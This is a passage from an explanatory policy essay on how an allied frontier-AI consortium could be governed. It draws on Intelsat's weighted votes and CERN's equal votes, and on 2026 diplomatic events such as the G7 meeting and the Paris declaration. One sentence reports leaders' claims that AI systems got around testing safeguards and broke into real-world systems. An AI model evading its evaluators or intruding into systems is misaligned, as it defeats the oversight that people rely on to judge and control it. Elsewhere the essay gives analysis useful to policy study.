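# Governance Rules for an Allied AI Consortium, with Intelsat, CERN, ESA and Airbus as Models

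## What allies would have to agree before sharing frontier AI

An allied AI consortium would be a joint project in which several democratic states, or companies from those states, share the cost, control and results of building advanced AI. Its advocates usually cite four older institutions as models. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and ESA is the European Space Agency. Airbus, the aircraft maker, began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German firms. The founders of each institution made different rules about who votes, who pays, who gets the work, and whether members may leave and what they may take with them.

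### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train one by running a very large program on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file that fits on ordinary storage drives, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run models.

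Most users never hold the model's weights. They send questions to the developer's data centre, and whoever runs it can refuse a question or close an account. If a government depends on this kind of access, the supplier or the supplier's own government can withdraw it. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after a US export-control order (export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a licence). In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access through a domestic American decision, with no European say and no appeal.

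A state with its own copy of the weights and its own data centre could keep running the model through such a quarrel. A developer would hesitate to hand over a copy because nobody can recall it, and anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards that the developer trained in. The next model needs another training run, with new chips, data and staff, so a state with last year's weights and no large data centre falls behind within a few model generations. Lasting control requires both the weights and the compute, and few countries have both. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a policy brief from Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, describes the United States and China as dominant in frontier models, compute and applications.

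### Building together, owning together, or regulating

Politicians use words like "coalition" and "international institution" for bodies that would do quite different things.

States create an intergovernmental organisation by agreement and give it its own legal personality, so that it can own buildings, hire staff and sign contracts. CERN and ESA are of this type, and both build technology or pay others to build it. Member states govern through a council. Such organisations are often immune from national courts and inspectors, which is a more serious matter at a site that trains dangerous models than at a physics laboratory.

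A company works under the ordinary law of the country where it has its seat. Its owners vote their shares, national courts can hear claims against it, and it can raise money from private investors. Airbus is the closest of the four models to this form, although the French, German and Spanish states now hold only minority stakes in it. Governments that choose this form get speed and commercial discipline, but they must share control with investors who have no duty to the public.

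Under a regulatory treaty, states agree on limits, tests or inspections for what others build, but build nothing together. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities that states and utilities own. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the AI body he wants to that agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency is an intergovernmental organisation, as a body that builds AI jointly could be, so the two differ in who owns the reactors or, for AI, the weights. Allies who sign a regulatory treaty may gain a right to inspect an American model, but not ownership of one, so they are no better placed than before if Washington cuts off access.

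Governments could do both, and they might have to, because an organisation that judges whether the models it trains are safe has a conflict of interest.

### Seven matters for the founding rules

Whichever form the founders choose, they have to write rules on membership, votes, vetoes, money and work-share, access to the technology, exit, and responsibility for safety.

Allies would have to agree on whether to admit non-democracies. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the non-democracies that have joined democracies in calling for control of frontier AI, and a consortium open only to democracies would exclude both. Allies would also have to agree on the role of companies, because private firms own the leading American models and a government cannot pool weights it does not own. Either the firms would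 have to join, or the government would have to buy or license the weights or compel the firms to provide them.

Votes can be equal, one for each state, or weighted, so that a member's votes depend on its investment or use. Take an invented project in which the United States provides 55% of the money and six allies provide 7.5% each:

| Rule | What the United States can do | What the six allies can do |
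|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | Needs three allies to pass a decision | Can pass any decision without it |
| Weighted votes, simple majority | Passes any decision alone | Can neither pass nor stop anything |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds majority | Needs two allies to pass a decision | Can pass nothing, but any five can block |

The two-thirds rule in the last row is a supermajority, a required share of votes above one half. It creates blocking minorities, which are sets of votes that can stop a decision but cannot pass one. In this example the United States is a blocking minority by itself, so it has a veto even without a treaty clause granting one.

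Whether a veto makes a project safer depends on which decision it applies to. Requiring two thirds of the votes to start a training run lets a worried minority prevent it, but the same requirement for shutting down a model already in use lets a single member with more than a third of the votes keep it running against the wishes of all the others. Founders therefore have to decide what happens when members fail to agree, separately for training, release, sharing of weights and shutdown.

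Allies would have to agree on what counts as a contribution. Chips, electricity, land and the time of scarce researchers are harder to compare than cash. Treasuries also want work-share, meaning a portion of the contracts, jobs or sites for their own country. Firms in ten countries can each make parts of a satellite, but a training run is much harder to divide because the chips have to exchange data constantly and engineers prefer to have them close together. The member that hosts the data centre is therefore likely to get most of the work. The machines would also depend on that host state's power grid and be subject to its police and courts.

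Members could have different levels of access to a model. A member might use the finished model through an interface, test it with the safeguards switched off, adapt it for its own hospitals or armed forces, or keep a full copy of the weights. If members write a rule that grants "access" without specifying which of these they mean, they will end up in a dispute as soon as the model is valuable.

Exit is harder to arrange for an AI project than for one that owns only buildings. A departing member takes people who know how the models work, and perhaps a copy of the weights, which it could promise to delete without anyone being able to verify that it had. Other members may therefore want to withhold weights from the start, which would give smaller members less reason to join. The rules must also cover expulsion, with a procedure that the largest payer cannot use as a threat in every budget round.

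On safety, allies would have to agree who tests a model, who can halt it, who must report an incident, and who pays when a model causes harm in a non-member country. Governments can divide these tasks, but any task the treaty does not assign falls, in practice, to the engineers on site.

### With the United States, or without it

In a US-led consortium, the allies would be joining the country that already has the leading AI companies. They could offer money, sites, energy, researchers and a large market. But they would struggle to bind the United States, because weights stored in American data centres stay under American law whatever the voting rules. A council vote to share a model would mean little if a US government department could block its export.

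If the allies build without the United States, they can write the rules and keep the weights on their own territory, but they must find the compute and talent and catch up with a frontier that keeps moving. They would also still depend on American suppliers. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report, described US firms as dominant in AI research, cloud computing and semiconductor design, so American export controls could still reach a European or Canadian data centre through its chips. Both designs now have a concrete version. A 2026 draft treaty sets out an American-led project, and a joint European lab launched on 2 December 2026.

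Many governments seem to want to work with American AI while also developing alternatives. In *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026), the Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen proposed on 16 June that the Netherlands help lead a European effort on compute, research and talent, arguing that access to AI must not depend on the unilateral decisions of third countries. A.J. Bhadelia, who runs government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, said in an Axios story that Ya Libnan republished as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that governments were concluding they should work with the American ecosystem where possible and build around it where not.

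### The G7 lunch at Évian

The June cut-off came days before the G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. On the last day they had a closed-door lunch with about a dozen technology executives. There, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for international cooperation on AI under American leadership. According to a CNBC report relayed by The Indian Express, Amodei wanted it to cover "structured access" to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint work on cyber attacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for something narrower, an international forum to set testing standards and give impartial analysis of risks.

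Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but the evidence is second-hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, traced the account of the proposal to two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously. The claim that other leaders also accepted an American lead came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Three days before the lunch, Gillies and Ma (2026) had reported Carney's view that the American restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on American providers. A country can want the United States to lead on standards without wanting to depend on it for models.

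According to Constantin, the coalition was to shape rules and standards. That puts it closer to a regulatory treaty with a trade bloc attached than to a consortium, and in the reported remarks allies got no share in the model weights and no vote on training. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* gave a broader account, in which the executives wanted American-led cooperation on developing the models themselves. It also reported a warning from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off access overnight.

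Delegates also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected non-Americans use advanced American models. They raised it mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner, and one diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The leaders reached no agreement on it. In the only paragraph on AI in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), they ask finance ministers, central banks and cyber experts to study the risks, and do not mention the coalition or the scheme.

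Nine days later, the phrase was used with a different meaning. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter reported in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Washington lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic resumed plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, and the European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos at the start of July, according to the story in Ya Libnan. Allies had regained access but had gained no say in the supplier's terms.

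### The September call and the Paris declaration

On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first list of signatories covered 20 countries and the European Commission, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states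 when models cross capability thresholds.

The call belongs to the regulatory type because its signatories proposed to oversee models, not to build one. The governments with the most to regulate, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, did not sign. Two days before its release, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The statement is not binding. It also sets no thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon went further in a London speech, calling for coalitions of like-minded countries to build the technology as well as govern it, according to Chatham House.

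The main follow-up came on 9 November, when Macron hosted leaders and AI executives in Paris. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, including Britain, France and Japan, which had all stayed out in September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

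The signatories promised common evaluation methods, a public repository of non-sensitive test results and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The Paris declaration is weaker on testing than the September call. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must meet the safety standards of national authorities. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. It cites the Évian meeting as groundwork but makes no promise about allied access to American models. It also omits the institution that the September signatories had asked the UN to explore. The closest provision is a line on exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reports would help.

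## Intelsat and votes weighted by use

Intelsat is the only one of the four models that the United States founded and led. In the early 1960s American companies and agencies were far ahead of everyone else in communications satellites, much as American companies now are in frontier AI, and the allies had to decide on what terms to join a project they could not match. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill propose modelling an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on early Intelsat. By AGI they mean AI that matches the best humans at nearly all economically valuable mental work.

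### Why Washington shared the system

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a Moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a field in which the Americans already led. He announced both plans in May. According to Hadshar and MacAskill, no ally had pressed for a joint system, and Washington committed to one before consulting any partner. It wanted influence in developing countries and wanted to prevent a private monopoly. The telephone company AT&T was planning a network of medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would have carried mostly traffic between rich countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations.

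Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962. The company's history of its first fifteen years (COMSAT, 1978) describes it as a privately owned corporation with a mandate to establish a global satellite system with organisations from other countries.

The Americans kept the talks out of the United Nations, where the Soviet Union could have delayed them and developing countries would have wanted one vote for each state. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, decided they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan to offset the European bloc. The agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964 and took effect at once for eleven countries, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the system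 reached every continent.

To get agreement that quickly, the negotiators made the 1964 rules temporary. An interim committee of members had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get better terms later. The Americans wanted control during the important early decisions, above all the choice of satellite.

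### The voting arithmetic of 1964

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains two agreements. Governments signed the main one. Each government, or a telecommunications body it chose, signed the second, the Special Agreement. Its annex gave every signatory a quota, which fixed the signatory's share of the costs, its share in the ownership of the satellites and its number of votes.

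The negotiators set the quotas from estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, as Hadshar and MacAskill explain. The annex gave Comsat 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and Germany 6.1% each. Comsat therefore owed $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost, and Britain owed $16.8 million.

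Other countries could join later, and everyone else's quota then shrank in proportion. The newcomers' original quotas could not add up to more than 17%:

| Members | Votes in 1964 (%) | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The American share could not fall below half, because 61% × 0.83 is 50.6%. Hadshar and MacAskill give the opening share as 60.1%, probably a slip for 61.0%, since 60.1% would make the lowest possible share 49.9%, not the 50.5% they report.

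The committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat, with more than half the votes, could pass them against every other member. The only obstacle was the quorum, which required the representatives present to hold at least 8.5 points more than the largest member held alone, so Comsat needed other members to attend.

A stricter rule applied to fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users and Comsat's own fee as manager. Decisions on these needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member held, which made the threshold 73.5 points in 1964. Members other than the United States held 39 points in total, so they could not pass such a decision without it. But the United States also needed 12.5 points from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so at least 4 had to come from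 Europe.

The Europeans could therefore block a listed decision if they stayed together, but not if states with 4 points or more sided with Washington. Britain, France and Germany each had more than that, so Washington needed to win over only one of them. For the first two phases of the system, the European veto also had a time limit. If the committee had not settled the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch within 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan.

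Newcomers weakened the Europeans further, because the European share shrank while the United States still needed only 12.5 points from other members on listed matters. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could supply those points together with Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European support. This assumes that the newcomers sided with Washington and that every member was represented on the committee. A seat required a quota of 1.5%, so the smallest members had to form groups to vote.

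Most decisions passed without a ballot, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey drawn in large part from conversations with language models. Voting shares still mattered, because delegates who knew they would lose a ballot had less reason to hold out for better terms.

### Comsat as manager and member

The interim agreement also made Comsat the system's manager. Comsat drew up the annual programmes and budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose the contractors, signed the contracts in its own name and ran the satellites. As the American member, it also cast 61% of the votes on its own proposals. The partners paid their share of its costs, including what it had spent before the agreements, plus a fee.

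The drafters built in some checks on Comsat. It needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000, and its fee was one of the listed matters that required 12.5 points from other members. Comsat also had to give representatives the information they needed to do their work. Other members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but the committee's choices needed Comsat's agreement.

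In an AI consortium, the manager would be the laboratory that trains the model. Its engineers would propose the next training run, estimate its cost and report on its risks, so the council would depend on them for most of its information. If the same company also cast the largest member's vote, the other members would have few ways to learn of problems the company preferred not to raise. They would need their own technical staff inside the laboratory, whom the manager could not choose or dismiss.

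### Contracts for the best bid

Under the interim agreement, Comsat and the committee had to buy the best equipment at the best price. They had to spread orders among members in rough proportion to the quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. The rule helped only firms that could match the best offer, and European firms in the 1960s rarely could. From the late 1960s into the 1980s, Intelsat bought its satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace, according to Pelton (2025).

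The permanent rules were less generous to the members' firms. From 1973 the quotas no longer counted, and a tie between bids went to the one that would do most to stimulate worldwide competition. Members got satellite service and a return on their capital, but no promise of orders for their industry.

An AI consortium that bought on price and quality would probably send most of its money to American chip designers and cloud companies. It would get a better data centre for the same budget, but a finance minister in Ottawa or Rome would have little to show at home for the contribution. Intelsat compensated its members with cheap, reliable telephone links. An AI consortium would have to compensate them with access to its models, so its access rules would matter more than Intelsat's did.

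### The settlement of 1973

Talks on the permanent rules opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, and the conference agreed the text in May 1971. It came into force on 12 February 1973, three years after the target date. The interim rules and the American majority stayed in place until then.

The allies had a promise of negotiations but no way to force a result, because the interim agreement had no expiry date. The new agreement also needed approval from two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the quotas, so it could not take effect without the United States. The United States signed anyway. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that it had always been willing to give up later influence for control over the early decisions, and by then it had made those decisions. An AI consortium could make the promise firmer by setting a date when the temporary votes lapse,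 whether or not the members have agreed on new ones.

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) has the full 1971 text. Intelsat became an intergovernmental organisation that owned its satellites itself, with three governing bodies:

| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member states | One each, two thirds for substance | Amendments, general policy, views on rival systems |
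| Meeting of Signatories | The states or telecommunications bodies that invested | One each, two thirds for substance | General rules on access, capacity and charges |
| Board of Governors | About twenty of the largest investors or groups, plus up to five regional groups | By use, with a cap of 40% | Budgets, contracts, building and running the system |

Under the treaty, each signatory had one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although a table in Hadshar and MacAskill's report lists those votes as weighted by use. The Board held most of the power and met at least four times a year. The Assembly normally met every two years and could mostly only make recommendations on policy.

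Investment shares now followed each member's actual use of the satellites instead of an estimate, so a country with a tenth of the traffic supplied about a tenth of the capital and received about a tenth of the return paid to owners. Intelsat charged every user the same rate. The best argument for weighting by use is that no member subsidises another for long, and the weights adjust without a new negotiation whenever traffic shifts.

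No governor on the Board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess went to the other governors in equal shares. For example, if one member's use entitled it to 52% on a board of twenty, it kept 40% and each of the other nineteen gained about 0.6 percentage points, a large increase for a member with 1% of the votes.

The Board could pass a substantive decision with the approval of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A member at the cap could by itself block a decision on the first route, since the others had only 60%, but not on the second, because seventeen of twenty governors could outvote it. To keep a veto, the United States needed three other governors on its side, whereas in 1964 it had needed none. To pass a decision by the first route, it needed at least three others with a combined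 26.7% of the votes. Similarly, treaty amendments could take effect with the approval of 85% of the member states even if the largest investors objected.

Comsat lost the management of Intelsat gradually. It worked for six more years under contract to the Board, and a Director General took charge by the end of 1976. Until then a Secretary General handled other business, but the treaty barred him from supervising Comsat. The delay gave the new organisation time to learn the work. An AI consortium that wanted to take over from an American laboratory would also have to learn the work, and would probably find it harder because experienced researchers could leave for better pay elsewhere.

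### Rival systems and the Symphonie launch

The founders' stated aim in 1964 was a single global system, and the United States wanted to keep regional systems out of the permanent agreement as well. The allies won a compromise under which a member that wanted its own satellites for international traffic had to consult the Assembly. The Assembly checked that the satellites were technically compatible with Intelsat's and would do it no significant economic harm, but it could only make recommendations, and had to do so within six months. The treaty did not apply to satellites that served only national security.

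A vote in Intelsat was of little use to a country that could not launch its own satellites. France and Germany jointly developed a communications satellite, Symphonie, and by the usual account the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. The US government controlled the rockets, which were outside the consortium, so it could set terms that its allies had not voted on. American export controls could work the same way today, as the June cut-off of Anthropic's models showed, so an AI treaty would have to cover export licences as well as votes.

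Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Because it had to charge all users the same rate, any price cut in rich countries also applied in poor ones, where it could otherwise have charged much more. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to support Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

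### How well the model fits AI

Hadshar and MacAskill argue that if states build AGI together, Intelsat is a neglected model that the United States might accept. They do not argue that states should build it together. They point out that Intelsat took two years to set up and gave its founders what they wanted. The United States got partners and legitimacy, and the allies got the technology and a say in how Intelsat was run. MacAskill worked out a fuller plan in 2026.

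Some wider evidence supports their view that allies would accept unequal votes. Forethought's 2026 survey notes that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they hold only about 3% and 1% of the votes. The United States, by contrast, stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes there. The survey tentatively concludes that Western allies could agree on weighted voting.

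Intelsat is a weaker model for the allies' say in the early years. Under the 1964 rules, Europe could veto decisions only if its members were almost completely united, and on the most urgent matters the veto expired after two months. The members chose the geostationary system that Washington preferred. The allies gained real blocking power only in 1973, when the satellites were already in orbit.

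The interim bargain also depended on a shared belief that the American lead would shrink. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that if American dominance in AI grew instead, the United States would have less reason to trade future influence for present control. The allies would also have more to lose, because if AI systems speed up work on their successors, the members could make the most important decisions during the interim period. A cap on American votes eight years later would then come too late.

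The most serious difference between Intelsat and an AI consortium is military value. Intelsat could leave the armed forces to their own classified systems because civilian and military satellites are separate objects. An AI model is harder to divide, since the same weights that help a programmer find mistakes can help an attacker find security holes. Hadshar and MacAskill expect the United States to be less willing to share such technology, and note that Intelsat already struggled to get technical information from military systems because of American arms-export rules. They suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) or giving full access only to a few founders.

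That remedy is hard to reconcile with the other large difference Hadshar and MacAskill describe. The United States needed little technology from its allies to build Intelsat, but its AI companies depend on chips made by TSMC in Taiwan and machines made by ASML in the Netherlands. They argue that this dependence makes a joint project more attractive to Washington and gives the allies more bargaining power. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands belongs to the Five Eyes. A consortium small enough to protect military secrets would leave out the partners with the most to offer, and a tier of lesser members might not satisfy a government that could bargain with technology the Americans cannot yet make themselves.

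The suppliers' advantage may also be temporary. Hadshar and MacAskill say it would fade if the United States built up its own chip industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. Suppliers therefore have a reason to negotiate early, unlike Europe in 1964, which was expected to benefit from waiting.

Votes weighted by use would not reflect this kind of contribution. The Netherlands had 1.0% of the votes in 1964, based on its telephone calls, and a formula that counted only each country's use of the models would probably give it a similarly small share now, however much the project depended on ASML. The founders would also have to count contributions in kind, and would lose the simplicity that made traffic an acceptable measure.

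The company at the centre of an AI consortium would also differ from Comsat. Comsat was new when Congress gave it the job, and the American government controlled the rockets and had developed much of the early satellite technology. Today private companies hold the leading models and most of the chips, so Washington would have to bring in one of them or build up a new company before the allies had anything to vote on.

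## CERN and equal votes for every state

Unlike Intelsat's founders, CERN's gave every member state one vote, whatever it pays. European governments agreed in February 1952 to plan a joint laboratory for high-energy particle physics. They finished the founding treaty in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. Politicians who call for a "CERN for AI" usually mean a large public laboratory that several countries pay for together. Some of CERN's rules on votes, money and openness suit AI much better than others.

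### The Council and its majorities

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended in 1971) gives each member state one vote on the Council and allows it up to two delegates. The Council sets policy, approves research programmes and adopts the budget. It also appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory and whose staff may not take instructions from any government.

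The majority needed depends on the decision. The CERN Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) list the cases, and the last column below applies them to today's 25 members.

| Majority needed | Main decisions | With 25 members |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | Admitting a member, amending the Convention | Any one state can block |
| Two thirds of all members | New programmes, the scale of contributions, appointing or dismissing the Director-General, expelling a member | 17 must agree, 9 can block |
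| Two thirds of members voting | Annual budget | 17 if all vote, 9 if only 13 vote |
| Simple majority of members voting | Everything else | 13 if all vote, 7 if only 13 vote |

Abstaining or staying away from a vote on a new programme has the same effect as voting against it, because the threshold is based on all members. In budget votes, states that abstain or stay away are not counted. For decisions of major importance, the Council can also require consensus, which means general support with no member objecting.

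Only full members vote, though associate members also pay and may attend many meetings. India, an associate, owes CHF 18.9 million for 2026, more than each of eleven full members, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. A full member can lose its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current year and the year before.

### Contributions by national income

Every three years the Council sets a scale of contributions based on each member's average net national income. Poorer members can get a reduction. The Council can also cap the share of a programme's cost that any one member must pay, and any state in that programme can veto a later change to the cap.

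CERN's members owe CHF 1.23 billion for 2026. Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.17%. Each member has one vote, so the 17 smallest contributors, who together pay 22.7%, could in theory approve a programme that the eight largest oppose. The nine smallest, who together pay 5.8%, could block one.

The states that pay most have some protection in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council on money. There the budget needs a majority by contributions as well as the usual vote by states. Under the committee's terms of reference, published by CERN (2022), the states in favour must pay at least 51% of all contributions and 70% of the contributions of those present, and abstentions count as votes against. When every state attends, Germany can therefore block a budget recommendation with Britain, France or Italy, since each of those pairs pays more than 30% of contributions.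 An undated draft resolution from CERN justifies such a rule on the grounds that financial decisions should be "satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions".

The second majority lets the large payers delay a proposal and gives them some bargaining power, but not a veto. If the committee fails to recommend a proposal, the Council discusses it and sends it back. If the committee fails to recommend it again, the Council may vote anyway, with one vote for each state. An AI consortium could copy this arrangement, but a large payer worried about a dangerous training run would gain little from postponing the decision by a few months.

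CERN does not guarantee its members contracts in proportion to their payments, although it monitors the balance. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists the two largest payers, Germany and Britain, as poorly balanced for supply contracts between March 2026 and February 2027.

Regular contributions are also not always enough to pay for very large machines. CERN expects its members to provide only half of the CHF 15 billion for the first phase of its next collider, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*

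### The United States pays in kind

The United States is not a member of CERN. The US government made its first agreement with the laboratory on 8 December 1997, to help build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre particle accelerator near Geneva. According to CERN (1997), the United States promised goods and services worth $531 million. Of this, $200 million was for the accelerator. Three American national laboratories would use $110 million of that to design and make advanced systems, and American firms would supply the other $90 million in equipment. The remaining $331 million was for parts of ATLAS and CMS, the two largest detectors, which American scientists were helping to design and build. CERN got equipment it needed, and most of the money could stay in American laboratories, universities and companies.

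On 19 December the Council welcomed American representatives as official observers, according to a second release from CERN (1997). Under the present rules, observer states may attend the Council's open meetings and, for items the Council selects, its restricted ones. They may not attend its closed meetings or vote.

A broader agreement followed in May 2015. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Co-operation Agreement concerning Scientific and Technical Co-operation in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2015) is a framework, and separate protocols set out the work on each project. The parties may use the results only for non-military purposes. Each side normally pays its own costs, and the work depends on the funds that legislators approve. Apart from some disputes over intellectual property, the parties must settle disagreements by consultation and may not take them to court.

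The 2015 agreement did not replace the 1997 agreement, which was to continue alongside it. The 2015 agreement renews automatically every five years unless a party gives notice, so it should still be in force. But the U.S. Department of Energy's online database lists both the 2015 agreement (*Co-Operation Agreement*) and the 1997 agreement (*International Co-operation Agreement*) as "Expired". Their present legal status is therefore uncertain.

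The cooperation has continued. Swissinfo reported in 2026 that Americans were the largest group of researchers at CERN, with about 2,000 people, and that the United States had given about CHF 80 million for new LHC magnets. In a statement of intent that Rameika (2024) dates to April 2024, the United States said it would help build the next collider if CERN's members chose it, "subject to appropriate domestic approvals", according to the text quoted in CERN Courier.

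The United States gets a good bargain from this, since its scientists use the machine, its firms get orders, and it owes no share based on national income. But CERN cannot be certain of American funding. The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut American support for the LHC to $12 million, from $20.5 million in 2024, according to Science|Business' *Trump budget cuts hit CERN and other global science partnerships*. A member's contribution does not depend on a foreign legislature's annual budget in this way.

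### Designs for a CERN for AI

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN-like institution for AI. In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a design for one. *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would study how models work, scale up promising methods, build applications and develop hardware. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is about eight times as much per year as CERN's members pay, but Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The Centre argues that money may not decide the AI race, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which got strong results with far fewer resources.

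The proposal's structure is modelled more on ARPA, the American defence research agency, than on CERN. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, and in-house teams would do the work that needs close collaboration or tight security. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a representative board, advised by two independent expert boards. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership would have tiers, so that more countries could join later without access to the most sensitive technology.

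The legal form also differs from CERN's. The Centre favours a joint undertaking, a body that the EU can create under its own treaties to run research programmes. It would be quicker to set up than an organisation that needs a new treaty ratified by every member state. But EU institutions adopt and amend the founding law of a joint undertaking, so Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have no vote on it. Amendments to CERN's Convention take effect only after every member has accepted them in writing. Even with equal votes on the board, the non-EU partners would have weaker guarantees than Norway or Switzerland has at CERN.

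The computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who helped found the European research network CLAIRE, have made a simpler proposal, urging Europe to build a single large centre. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has said that the idea of a CERN for AI lacks a detailed plan. The Centre, to which he gave comments, supplies part of such a plan in its chapters on governance, membership, funding and legal form.

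A single centre would suit training runs, which are hard to divide among sites, but would put most of the jobs and legal control in one country. CERN faced the same problem, and its members accepted a laboratory near Geneva partly because they all received the results.

Some critics call a CERN for AI a distraction from treaties and inspection. A public laboratory would not by itself restrain the private companies that already build frontier models, and it could become another competitor under pressure to move quickly. Governments would spend years bargaining over its site and budget, and it would compete with an inspectorate for many of the same experts.

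Supporters can reply that inspectors need to understand what they inspect, and that people who have trained large models are harder to mislead. They can add that neither the United States nor China signed the September call for control of frontier models, while European governments can start a laboratory without asking either. Even so, the competition for experts would remain. The distraction argument is strongest against a laboratory that tries to match the American companies, and much weaker against one that studies how to test models and make them safe, since inspectors could use its results.

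### The duty to publish
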